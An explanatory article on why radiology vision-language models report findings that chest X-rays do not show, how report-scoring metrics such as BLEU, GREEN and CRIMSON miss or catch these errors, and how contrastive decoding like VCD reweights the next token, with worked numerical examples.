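# Hallucination in radiology vision-language models: how decoding and retrieval methods work and how they are compared

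## What is a hallucinated finding, and why do vision-language models write one?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text about the image. In radiology, researchers build VLMs to answer questions about chest X-rays and to draft the reports that radiologists would otherwise dictate. The drafts are fluent, but some describe disease that the X-ray does not show. A hallucinated finding is a clinical finding that the model states but the image does not support.

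*MedHEval* (Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of errors in medical VLMs, includes a typical case. A model describing a chest X-ray reported cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, where there was none. It put the heart's outline at 16 cm, which made the non-existent condition look severe, and described a spleen that was not in the image. Mistakes like this can lead to unnecessary treatment. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, on a normal X-ray, which could prompt a doctor to insert a chest tube the patient does not need.

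### How a model turns an X-ray into a report

One example is LLaVA-Med, a 2023 biomedical version of LLaVA, a general-purpose VLM. Most comparisons of remedies use it. According to *CCD* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a decoding method for radiology, LLaVA-Med's developers took images and captions from a large biomedical collection and had GPT-4 write instructions and answers about them, without human annotators. They then trained the model first to match images with text and then to follow open-ended instructions. Version 1.5 combines an image encoder with Mistral-7B, a language model of about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its training covered a broad range of biomedical images and did not emphasize chest X-rays.

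The image encoder divides the X-ray into small patches and converts them into lists of numbers. A projection layer then maps these lists into the space that the language model uses for words. From there on the image is a run of tokens, the units a language model reads and writes, which for text are words or pieces of words. The language model receives the image tokens together with the prompt, for instance an instruction to describe the findings, and produces the report one token at a time. At step $t$ it computes

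$$z_t = f_\theta(v, x, y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ stands for the image tokens, $x$ for the prompt, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens written so far and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The result $z_t$ contains one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_{t,w}}}{\sum_u e^{z_{t,u}}}.$$

Suppose the model has written "The heart is" and the leading candidates for the next token are "enlarged" with a logit of 2.0, "normal" with 1.5 and "borderline" with 0. If all other tokens score too low to matter, the probabilities are 57%, 35% and 8%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "enlarged", so the same image and prompt yield the same report every time. Sampling draws a token according to these probabilities, and would write "normal" about one time in three. A setting called temperature divides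 the logits before they are converted to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "enlarged" rises to 72%, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Beam search keeps several partial sentences at once, extends each by a token, and retains those with the highest combined probability. Suppose that no continuation of "enlarged" has a probability above 50%, while "normal" is followed by "in" (as in "normal in size") with a probability of 90%. A search with two beams then ranks "normal in" first at 31%, ahead of the best sentence with "enlarged" at 29% at most, whereas greedy decoding would already have chosen "enlarged". Zhang and colleagues call greedy decoding the standard setting for radiology models.

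None of these procedures checks a finished sentence against the X-ray. The image affects the report only through the logits, where other influences on a token's probability can outweigh it. Each token also becomes input for the next step, so an early mistake affects later tokens. Once the model has written "The heart is enlarged", words that usually accompany an enlarged heart become more probable, which may be how the 16 cm in the case above arose.

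### The two collections and the two tasks

Most experiments use one or both of two public collections. MIMIC-CXR comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and holds 377,110 images from 227,835 imaging studies, each with the radiologist's free-text report. IU-Xray, from Indiana University, is far smaller, with 7,470 images and 3,955 reports by Zhang and colleagues' count. (Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, put the number of reports at 2,955, possibly because they counted a filtered version.)

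A study may include a frontal view, taken through the chest from the front or back, and a lateral view, taken from the side. In the report, the "findings" section describes what the radiologist sees, and the "impression" section condenses it into a diagnosis. Other sections give the reason for the examination ("indication"), how staff took the images ("technique"), the patient's history, and the earlier scans the radiologist consulted ("comparison"). Researchers usually give the model a single frontal image and ask it to write the findings section. In MIMIC-CXR's official test set, 2,461 studies have both a frontal image and a findings section to compare with the model's output.

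That task is report generation. In the other common task, visual question answering (VQA), the model answers a question about the image, usually with yes or no. Wang and Li tested six models on both tasks, using the same 856 images from MIMIC-CXR. Among the five models that generate free text, 21% to 65% of answers to targeted questions contained an error, compared with 82% to 97% of open-ended descriptions. A description makes many statements, and any one of them can be wrong, so the gap does not show that a model interprets an image more accurately when asked a precise question.

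### Invented findings and other errors

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for different things. Wang and Li apply it to eight types of error, including fabrication (a hallucinated finding), omission (a missed finding), wrong location and wrong severity. For example, a report has the wrong location if it places a left-sided effusion (fluid around the lung) on the right, and the wrong severity if it calls a mild effusion large. Of the 44,888 errors that Wang and Li counted, half were fabrications and 30% were omissions. Their headline result, that 62% to 82% of outputs contain a hallucination, therefore includes outputs whose only error is an omission.

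Errors on normal X-rays are a clearer measure of invented findings, because these images contain no abnormalities to omit. On normal X-rays, 89% of the outputs of Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of those of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 contained an error. These figures probably overstate how often the models invent disease unprompted, because one of the three prompts asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of possible explanations. Wang and Li note that asking for one invites speculation when the image is normal.

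Judging a remedy requires separating invented findings from omitted ones, because a model can make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other. Wang and Li combined their six models by voting. Requiring at least three models to mention a finding, rather than just one, lowered the fabrication rate from 0.329 to 0.054 but raised the omission rate from 0.124 to 0.530.

A false denial, such as "no pleural effusion" written about a patient who has one, can be classed as a hallucination or an omission. Zou and colleagues count it as a hallucination because the image contradicts the model's statement, but they exclude findings that the model does not mention. A keyword method like Wang and Li's would treat the false denial as an omission.

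In an error of comparison, the generated report refers to an earlier scan that the model was not given. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, quote a report that describes a pneumothorax as "new from prior exam" although no earlier examination accompanied the image. To see how often models make this error, they trained MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM from Google, on single images without clinical context and searched its output for 33 words and phrases such as "unchanged", "worsened" and "compared to". At least one appeared in 22.9% of the findings sections and 43.8% of the impressions. These figures are rough because the list includes "increased", which a radiologist can use to describe lung markings without any earlier image in mind. The error arises because radiologists routinely compare with earlier scans, and a model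 trained on their reports learns the phrases without having the scans.

### Why the report is only a stand-in for the image

To decide whether a finding is a hallucination, someone would ideally look at the X-ray. With thousands of generated reports that is expensive, and most studies compare the output with the reference report, the radiologist's own, instead. Wang and Li's answer key consists of labels that software extracted from the reports, supplemented by the reports themselves. Zou and colleagues define a hallucination by its relation to the image, yet for their main experiments two language models compared each generated statement with the reference answer, and the researchers kept the labels on which both agreed. (For a separate set of 200 statements, two clinicians reviewed the labels.)

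Whether a finding counts as hallucinated can depend on whether it is checked against the image or the radiologist's report, because the two can differ. A radiologist writes for the doctor who ordered the scan and may leave out an old fracture or a harmless scar, so a model that correctly mentions one appears to have invented it. The report can also include findings that the model could not see. One reference report in Zou and colleagues' paper describes minimal effusions at the back of the chest that were "better appreciated on the lateral than on the frontal radiograph". A model with only the frontal view might reasonably say nothing about them, but this would count as an omission when compared with the report. In this case the model wrote "Bilateral pleural effusion", which the paper labels "hallucinated" even though the report mentions effusions on both sides. The label may reflect what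 the frontal image shows, or the comparison may have gone wrong.

Some small test sets have a better answer key than the reference report. Radiologists hand-labelled the X-rays in the test set of CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, used 518 of these cases to evaluate a model trained on MIMIC-CXR. For other test sets, "hallucinated" in a results table usually means "absent from the reference report".

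### Where false findings come from

**Language priors.** A language model learns which words tend to follow others, and this language prior affects what it writes whatever the image shows. Myronenko and colleagues reproduce a hospital report that mentions a small pneumothorax and, in the next sentence, a chest tube. Doctors insert chest tubes to drain trapped air, so it is natural for a report to mention both. A model trained on many such reports may give "pneumothorax" a high probability whenever a tube is visible, even after the air has gone. In *MedVH*, Gu, Yin and colleagues (2024) suspected that terms which often appear together cause hallucinations in medical models, and that longer texts offer more opportunity for this. They had LLaVA-Med write reports on chest X-rays from a sample of 200, and counted 73.7% of the diseases it mentioned as hallucinations.

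Wang and Li's data only partly support the idea that longer outputs are more likely to contain errors. Outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for outputs without errors, but much of that difference comes from mixing short answers with long descriptions. Length modestly predicted error among the open-ended descriptions and did not predict it among the answers to targeted questions.

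If a model's answers hardly depend on the X-ray, its language prior largely determines them. Wang and Li found an extreme case in LLaVA-NeXT, a general-purpose VLM that mostly answered yes when asked whether a given disease was present. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on images with the disease and on images without it, was 50.0%, the same as if it had given every image the same answer. Gemini 3 Flash scored only slightly higher, at 52.7%. Qwen2-VL tended to answer no, correctly identifying 88.8% of absent findings but only 20.8% of those present.

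A model may also read the image correctly and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. Chang and colleagues asked a model what could have caused a consolidation, an area where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces. The model described the consolidation correctly but named asthma and pleural effusion as causes, when the right answer was pulmonary edema or lung cancer. The error came from missing medical knowledge, so reading the X-ray more accurately would not have prevented it.

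**Scarce and unbalanced training data.** Privacy rules limit how many medical images developers can use, and common diseases dominate the available images. In Wang and Li's results, models most often invented lung opacity, pleural effusion and cardiomegaly, which are all common findings. They most often missed rarer findings, with omission rates of 75.0% for fractures and 71.2% for pneumothorax. Wang and Li attribute this pattern to how often each finding appears in the training data. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the models' errors and did not test it by varying the training data. Their sample also contained only 18 fractures and 21 cases of pneumothorax, and some of those labels may be wrong because the extraction software is less reliable on rare findings.

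**Misleading prompts.** Gu and colleagues suggested an answer to a multiple-choice question and asked the model to explain why it was right or wrong. LLaVA-Med disagreed with only 30.8% of wrong suggestions but 54.0% of correct ones. The suggestions clearly influenced the model, but not by making it more likely to agree with the user.

Zhang and colleagues tested more closely how prompt text affects reports. They gave LLaVA-Med 1.5 a frontal X-ray from MIMIC-CXR and a standard instruction, using greedy decoding, then repeated the run with one section of the patient's real report added to the prompt. The table shows some of the results on a scale from 0 to 100. RadGraph F1 measures agreement with the reference report on clinical entities and the relations between them, and each of the other columns measures agreement on a single condition.

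| Section added to the prompt | RadGraph F1 | Pleural effusion F1 | Cardiomegaly F1 | Edema F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.59 | 54.24 | 7.49 | 11.59 |
| Indication | 7.01 | 48.38 | 14.39 | 15.11 |
| Technique | 7.35 | 53.22 | 8.01 | 0.90 |
| Comparison | 5.88 | 41.84 | 6.29 | 2.67 |
| History | 7.53 | 52.29 | 12.61 | 12.48 |
| All sections | 5.80 | 43.18 | 11.45 | 19.19 |

Of the sections added individually, "comparison" lowered the scores most overall. It refers to earlier examinations that the model cannot see, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this mismatch makes invented content more likely. The X-ray was the same in every run, so the added text alone lowered the effusion score by more than twelve points. F1 scores don't measure how many false findings the text produced, because they fall when a model misses findings as well as when it invents them. The drop for effusion could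 consist largely of omissions. Some added text also helped, as the indication nearly doubled the score for cardiomegaly, though from a very low base.

Clinical text in a prompt is a hazard mainly for a model that has not been trained to use it. Kang and colleagues gave MedGemma-4B the indication, technique, comparison, earlier studies and additional views in both training and testing. Its clinical accuracy score on the findings section rose from 40.19 to 43.43 on their main test set. Supplying the context only in testing helped little on some test sets and did slight harm on another. Training with context also cut the share of findings sections that referred to absent scans from 22.9% to 10.7%, even when the researchers withheld the context in testing.

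### Two families of remedy

Developers can address these causes without redesigning the model. Decoding methods change how the next token is chosen from the logits, usually to weaken the language prior or strengthen the influence of the image. VCD, DoLa and OPERA come from work on general-purpose models, while Zhang and colleagues' Clinical Contrastive Decoding is a version for radiology that uses predictions from a separate disease classifier. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) methods search for past cases that resemble the new X-ray and add their reports to the prompt. These reports supply medical wording and knowledge that the model may lack, but they also contain other patients' findings, and the prompt experiment showed that a model's output can change considerably with the text it receives.

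## How are answers and reports scored, and what does BLEU miss?

Some scores for answers and reports barely change when a model invents a finding, so a higher score does not always mean fewer hallucinations.

### Scores for yes-or-no questions

The correct answers for a VQA test usually come from radiology reports. In *MMed-RAG*, a paper on a retrieval method, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 turn reports into yes-or-no questions and check its output, then removed faulty questions by hand. Their test had 2,573 questions on 589 images from IU-Xray and 3,470 on 700 images from MIMIC-CXR.

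When the question is whether a finding is present, each answer falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a correct yes and a true negative (TN) a correct no. A false positive (FP) is a yes about a finding the patient does not have, which makes it a hallucinated finding. A false negative (FN) is a no about a finding the patient does have. From these counts,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

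F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$.

Suppose the correct answer is yes for 30 of 100 questions about whether a finding is present. Model A answers yes to 20 of those 30, but also to 10 of the other 70. Model B answers yes to only 10 questions, all correctly. Both models are 80% accurate, although A invented ten findings and B none. A has the higher F1, at 67% against 50%, because B missed more findings. Of these three metrics, only precision is higher for the model that didn't hallucinate, at 100% for B against 67% for A.

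AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when a model gives a probability that the answer is yes instead of only answering yes or no. It equals the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question whose correct answer is yes than to one whose correct answer is no. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If researchers calculate AUROC from yes-or-no answers alone, it equals balanced accuracy.

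Free-text answers are harder to score. For one VQA test, Zhang and colleagues looked for each correct label in the model's answer and did not count extra findings as errors, because it is hard to decide which additions in a free-text sentence are hallucinations. Precision is therefore always 100%, and F1 depends only on recall. A recall of 26.17% gives an F1 of about 41.5%, and adding false findings to the answers would not lower recall or F1.

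### How BLEU works

BLEU dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation. It measures how many n-grams, or runs of $n$ consecutive words, a generated text shares with a reference text. The precision $p_n$ is the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the reference, where each n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs there. BLEU-$N$ combines the precisions up to length $N$:

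$$\text{BLEU-}N = BP\cdot\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n\right),\qquad BP=\begin{cases}1 & c\ge r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c<r.\end{cases}$$

The exponential is the geometric mean of the precisions. $BP$ is the brevity penalty, which lowers the score when the generated text ($c$ words) is shorter than the reference ($r$ words). Without it, a model could score well by writing only a few words that are likely to match the reference.

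Take the reference "there is no pneumothorax or pleural effusion" and two possible outputs:

- "there is a pneumothorax or pleural effusion", which is false on both counts;
- "lungs are clear without effusion or pneumothorax", which is correct.

All three texts have seven words, so there is no brevity penalty. The false output differs from the reference by one word. It shares six of seven single words, four of six pairs, two of five triples and one of four runs of four words, and its BLEU-4 is

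$$\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\cdot\tfrac{4}{6}\cdot\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.49.$$

The correct output shares three single words but no pair. Since one zero makes the geometric mean zero, its BLEU-4 is 0. (Software often avoids such zeros by smoothing, which replaces them with small values, or by pooling n-gram counts over the whole test set.)

Two other common scores also get this example wrong. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text to get precision and recall, then combines them into an F-score. METEOR matches single words, counting synonyms and words with the same stem as matches. It weights recall more than precision and lowers the score when the matched words are scattered or in a different order. The table uses METEOR's original formula.

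| Output | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False: "there is a pneumothorax or pleural effusion" | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Correct: "lungs are clear without effusion or pneumothorax" | 0.43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

### Why stock phrases raise BLEU

Many chest X-rays are normal, and radiologists describe them in similar words: the heart is normal in size, the lungs are clear, there is no effusion or pneumothorax. If a model writes these sentences for every patient, its reports will share long runs of words with many reference reports. Reports on abnormal X-rays contain some of these sentences too, because a radiologist who finds a nodule still notes that the heart and pleura look normal.

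The important finding in a report may be only a few words long. Suppose a reference report has 30 words of standard normal statements followed by "there is a small pneumothorax". If the model reproduces the 30 words and leaves out the last sentence, every n-gram it wrote is in the reference, and only the brevity penalty lowers its BLEU score, to $e^{1-35/30}\approx 0.85$. If the patient is healthy and the model adds that sentence to an otherwise perfect report, the score is again about 0.85. A correct report in different words could score far lower than either.

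The same effect appeared in Zhang and colleagues' prompt test, described in the previous section. Adding the patient's indication to the prompt raised LLaVA-Med's BLEU from 0.95 to 1.09 on a scale from 0 to 100, while RadGraph F1 fell. They attribute slight rises in word-overlap scores to the clinical text in the prompt, which reads like a report and whose style the model may imitate.

### "BLEU" is not one scale

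BLEU scores from different papers are often not comparable. On IU-Xray, Xia and colleagues report a BLEU of 31.38 for their method, and Zhang and colleagues report 3.31 for theirs. The first figure is described as an average of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, while the second is BLEU-4 alone. Averaging raises the score because shorter n-grams are easier to match. The false sentence in the example above has a BLEU-4 of 0.49 but an average of 0.68.

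An appendix to *MMed-RAG* gives a BLEU-4 of 9.34, which removes most of the difference. The rest could come from differences in the models, their training or the test data, among other causes. Xia and colleagues used LLaVA-Med 1.5 with additional training and tested it on 589 images. Zhang and colleagues used MAIRA-2, a radiology model from Microsoft, without further training, and compared its output with the findings sections of 3,307 cases. The two papers' ROUGE-L scores are much closer, at 25.59 and 20.77.

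The method's four scores in the appendix (56.48, 32.67, 15.56 and 9.34) average 28.51, not 31.38. Also, for eight of the ten methods listed, BLEU-4 is almost exactly 60% of BLEU-3 on all three datasets. Separately measured scores would normally vary more, so there is reason to be cautious about this breakdown.

The same model can get different scores on the same collection. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RadEval*, published software that calculates most of the metrics in this section, and used it to measure a BLEU of 3.0 for MAIRA-2 on the findings sections of MIMIC-CXR. Zhang and colleagues, who gave the model a single frontal image, got 1.61 with the same software. Xu and colleagues tested slightly fewer studies and allowed several images where a model supported them.

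Papers also differ in which part of the report they score. *Fact-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Augmentation for Accurate Medical Radiology Report Generation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) joins the findings and the impression into one text. It measures word overlap with ROUGE-L and does not report BLEU. It also uses BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words instead of the words themselves and so gives some credit for paraphrases.

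### Scores based on clinical content

CheXbert is a language model that labels fourteen observations in a report, such as edema or pneumothorax, as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Researchers calculate CheXbert F1 by running the model on the generated and reference reports and comparing the two sets of labels. Wording affects this score much less than it affects BLEU, but the labels don't record location or severity, so a report that puts an effusion on the wrong side can get full marks. Findings outside the fourteen don't affect the score.

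Many papers report F1 for only five of the labels: atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. Pneumothorax is not among them, so a model can falsely report one without changing this score. The choice of labels can change the score greatly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on IU-Xray, MAIRA-2's reports scored 4.02 on the five labels and 24.14 on all fourteen. One likely reason is that the fourteen include "no finding", which gives credit for correctly calling an X-ray normal.

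**RadGraph F1.** RadGraph is a model that converts a report into a list of clinical entities, such as "lung" or "opacity", and the relations between them, such as "located at" or "suggestive of". If $A$ and $B$ are the lists for the two reports, Sun and colleagues calculate their similarity as

$$\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

A RadGraph-based score covers far more than fourteen findings and can detect a wrong location. However, it depends on how accurately RadGraph reads the text, and synonyms such as "enlarged heart" and "cardiomegaly" may not match. Researchers also use different rules for what counts as a match. Xu and colleagues calculated three variants of the score for one set of CheXagent's reports on MIMIC-CXR and got 26.8, 24.2 and 17.4.

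**RaTEScore** also starts by extracting medical entities, but compares them by meaning, so synonyms can match. It gives more weight to entities that matter for diagnosis and is designed to handle negation. It produces a single similarity value, so readers can't see from the score which findings are wrong, and it doesn't account for the patient's age or the reason for the examination.

**Error counts by a language model.** GREEN, from 2024, uses a language model of about seven billion parameters to compare the two reports and list errors. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reproduces its prompt, which has six categories: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison that is not in the reference, and a missing comparison with an earlier study. The language model also sorts errors into clinically significant and insignificant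 ones. The score is

$$\text{GREEN}=\frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings}+\text{significant errors}}.$$

A reader can see which errors lowered the score, a clear advantage over BLEU. But matches on normal findings can hide a serious error. For example, a report with nine correct statements and one invented pneumothorax scores 0.9. The prompt also contains a contradictory instruction for the language model to evaluate "only the findings that appear in both reports", which, taken literally, would exclude invented and missing findings.

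In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the problem with normal findings by using GPT-5.2 to extract only abnormal ones. Their metric gives each finding a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it would change treatment but is not urgent, 0.25 if it has little clinical effect, and 0 if it is harmless or expected at the patient's age. The basic score is $(C-E)/W$, where $C$ is the credit for correct findings, $E$ is the weight of false findings and $W$ is the total weight of the findings in the reference report. A correct finding earns less credit if the model gets an important detail wrong, such as the side of the chest.

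If the reference contains an urgent pneumothorax and a moderate effusion, then $W=1.5$. A model that reports the effusion, misses the pneumothorax and invents a nodule has $C=0.5$ and $E=0.5$. It scores 0, the same as a standard normal report would. On a normal X-ray, a normal report scores 1. A report with an invented urgent finding scores −0.5, because a separate formula keeps negative scores above −1.

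**Scoring against the image.** All these metrics compare a report with a reference report, which can omit findings. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) scores reports against the X-ray instead. The medical model MedGemma-27B estimates the probability that each of 69 findings is present, using the X-ray and five descriptions by another model. If the probability is $I$, stating the finding adds $I-0.75$ to the report's score, denying it adds $0.25-I$, and leaving it out adds nothing. For example, if a pneumothorax has a probability of 0.02, stating it lowers the score by 0.73 and denying it raises the score by 0.23. The full score also takes into account how confident the estimate is and how relevant the finding is to the reason for the examination.

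The model that reads the image to score a report can make mistakes too. When Schwartz and colleagues replaced MedGemma-27B with the smaller MedGemma-4B, agreement with radiologists' rankings fell from 73.1% to 43.3%, which is below chance. Even with the larger model, 23.4% of radiologists' own reports scored below zero, worse than an empty report. No one reviewed these cases to see whether the radiologist or the model was wrong.

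### Do the scores agree with radiologists?

In 2023 Feiyang Yu and colleagues released ReXVal, the collection that most later papers use to test metrics. It covers 50 studies from MIMIC-CXR with four candidate reports each, and six radiologists counted the errors in all 200 candidates. The team also produced RadCliQ, a formula that combines BLEU, BERTScore and two clinical scores to predict radiologists' error counts. The candidates are real reports of other patients, not AI-written ones, and each was chosen because it scored highly on BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity or RadGraph F1 when compared with the correct report.

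Schwartz and colleagues checked whether each metric gave the higher score to the candidate with fewer errors in pairs written for the same X-ray. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which it did, excluding ties. Guessing would give 50%, and an asterisk marks results that were not significantly better than that. RadFact is another metric that uses a language model, which checks each generated sentence against the reference.

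| Metric | Hallucinated findings | Omissions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 77.7 | 68.7 | 76.9 |
| GREEN | 71.4 | 68.5 | 73.9 |
| RadRef | 69.8 | 70.2 | 73.1 |
| RadFact | 76.9 | 55.8* | 72.6 |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2 | 49.7* | 65.3 |
| CheXbert F1 | 56.2* | 63.6 | 59.3 |
| BERTScore | 56.0* | 55.3* | 57.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 46.1* | 51.9* | 50.2* |
| BLEU-4 | 42.2* | 49.1* | 45.1* |

BLEU did no better than chance, but the test put it at an unusual disadvantage. One of the four candidate reports for each X-ray was chosen for its high BLEU score, so BLEU tends to rank that report first however many errors it contains. The other metrics used to choose candidates have the same disadvantage, but GREEN and CRIMSON do not.

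Baharoon and colleagues used the same collection and got better results for BLEU. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order when there are no ties. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Across the four groups of candidates, analysed separately, agreement with the number of significant errors ranged from 0.13 to 0.52 for BLEU, from 0.62 to 0.70 for GREEN and from 0.61 to 0.71 for CRIMSON.

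The difference probably comes from comparing reports on different patients. Complicated cases tend to have long reports, with more room for errors and fewer stock phrases to match. BLEU can therefore seem to detect errors when it mostly reflects how difficult the case is. Schwartz and colleagues found that report length alone correlated with the error count (τ = 0.55) when they pooled all the patients. *ReEvalMed* (2025) also argues that a high correlation with ReXVal is not enough to show that a metric is clinically reliable.

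Baharoon and colleagues also wrote 30 test cases in which three radiologists agreed on how to rank the candidate reports. CRIMSON ranked all 30 correctly, compared with 10 for GREEN, 8 for CheXbert F1, 5 for RadGraph F1 and 4 for BLEU. The cases help show how the older metrics fail, but CRIMSON's perfect score is weaker evidence, because its developers built the test around the principles they had designed CRIMSON to follow.

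AI-written reports are a more relevant test. Xu and colleagues had radiologists mark errors in three AI-generated reports for each of 208 studies, drawn from three collections. When they compared reports on the same study, GREEN agreed best with the radiologists, with higher scores going to reports with fewer significant errors (τ = 0.195). This means it ranked roughly 60% of pairs correctly. BLEU was close at 0.153, but its figure comes from only 89 of the studies, compared with 159 for GREEN. When they pooled all the reports, BLEU did not agree significantly with the error counts, and reports with a higher CheXbert F1 had slightly more errors.

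The metrics did worse on hallucinations, and none significantly tracked the number of false findings. GREEN came closest, with a τ of 0.082. Omissions were much easier to detect, with a τ of about 0.5 for CheXbert F1. CheXbert F1 also did better on omissions than on false findings in ReXVal, so a higher score may largely mean that a model misses fewer findings.

Which model looks better can also depend on the metric. On the ReXGradient dataset, Xu and colleagues reported a GREEN score of 44.5 for CheXagent and 33.6 for a model trained by the CheXpert Plus team. On CheXbert F1 with fourteen labels, CheXagent scored lower, at 5.5 compared with 21.0. Their BLEU scores were almost the same, at 3.3 and 3.5.

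A metric can also score an empty report above a model's report. Schwartz and colleagues compared MAIRA-2's reports on 150 studies with an empty report. The empty report scored higher in 1.0% of cases on BLEU-4, 10.7% on GREEN, 54.7% on CRIMSON and 90.7% on BERTScore, counting ties as half. The CRIMSON result may be fair, since false findings can make a report worse than a blank one. Even so, a method could raise some scores by making a model write less.

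In the same paper, two radiologists compared 100 AI-generated reports with the X-rays. CRIMSON was the only metric that ranked reports by false findings significantly better than chance for both readers, at about 76%. GREEN's results were 52% for one reader and 59% for the other, neither significant. BLEU-4 reached 63% for one reader but 47% for the other.

The radiologists often disagreed. In Schwartz and colleagues' study, the reliability of one reader's error count was 0.21, where 1 means perfect consistency. Using both readers' counts raised it to 0.35, so averaging over more readers would help. In *RadMatch* (2026), two of four radiologists read each of 300 CT reports, and they disagreed more about which errors were clinically significant than about which errors were present.

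## How do VCD, DoLa and OPERA change the choice of the next word?

Researchers can add VCD, DoLa and OPERA to an existing VLM without collecting data or retraining it. Their developers tested them on everyday photographs or on text alone, and good results there may not carry over to medicine. *VGS-Decoding* (Kolli, Dukre and colleagues, 2026) found that all three often lowered accuracy on medical questions.

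VCD and DoLa are both forms of contrastive decoding. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, give the general rule as

$$p=\text{softmax}\big(z^{+}+\alpha\,(z^{+}-z^{-})\big),$$

where $z^{+}$ contains the logits of the better prediction, $z^{-}$ those of a weaker one, and $\alpha$ sets how much the difference counts. A token gains most if the better prediction rates it far above the weaker one. In 2022 Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues applied this idea to text, with a large language model supplying the better prediction and a small one the weaker. VCD gets its weaker prediction by adding noise to the image, and DoLa by reading off what the model would have predicted at an earlier layer. OPERA makes no such comparison. It changes how beam search ranks partial sentences.

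### VCD: comparing the image with a noisy copy

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) aims to stop models from naming objects that a photograph does not contain. The researchers first added noise to images to make them harder to see. In a photograph that included a black banana, the probability of "black" fell as the noise increased, and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green", the colours that bananas usually have in text. With noisy images, models also invented more objects that are common in the training data, and more that often appear beside the objects in the picture.

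A prediction from a noisy image is therefore a rough measure of the language prior, and VCD (visual contrastive decoding) subtracts it:

1. Make a noisy copy $v'$ of the image $v$ before the model starts writing.
2. At each step, run the model on both images with the same prompt and the same text so far. This gives the original logits $z$ and the noised logits $z'$.
3. Discard the tokens that the model finds improbable given the real image.
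4. Give each remaining token $w$ the score $s_w=(1+\alpha)\,z_w-\alpha\,z'_w$.
5. Convert the scores to probabilities, choose a token, and add it to the text in both runs.

The noise is Gaussian and is added over 500 or 999 small steps, depending on the benchmark. Leng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 in their main experiments, so the score is twice the original logit, minus the logit from the noised image.

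Suppose an X-ray shows a pleural effusion, but the model slightly prefers "edema". The original logits are 2.0 for "effusion" and 2.2 for "edema". With the noisy copy, "effusion" drops to 0.5, while "edema" only drops to 2.0, because most of its score came from the language prior. The adjusted scores are

$$s_{\text{effusion}}=2(2.0)-0.5=3.5,\qquad s_{\text{edema}}=2(2.2)-2.0=2.4.$$

The supported word now wins. If these are the only two candidates, its probability rises from 45% to 75%.

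### When the contrast makes an error worse

The same formula can harm a correct answer. Suppose another X-ray shows a faint nodule, and the candidates are "nodule" and "normal". The table shows these two candidates alongside the earlier pair.

| Token | Original logit | Noised logit | Drop | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| effusion (true) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| edema (false) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
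| nodule (true) | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| normal (false) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

"Normal" was ahead of "nodule" by 0.2 and is now ahead by 0.7. The probability of the correct word falls from 45% to 33%.

To see when this happens, let $A$ be the token that the image supports and $B$ its rival, and write $\Delta=z-z'$ for the drop in a token's logit under noise. The adjusted score is then $z+\alpha\Delta$, and

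$$s_A-s_B=(z_A-z_B)+\alpha\,(\Delta_A-\Delta_B).$$

The second term is the whole effect of VCD on this pair. Since $\alpha$ is positive, VCD helps only if $\Delta_A>\Delta_B$, that is, if the supported token loses more score under noise than its rival does. To overturn a wrong choice, the gain must also exceed the rival's original lead:

$$\alpha\,(\Delta_A-\Delta_B)>z_B-z_A.$$

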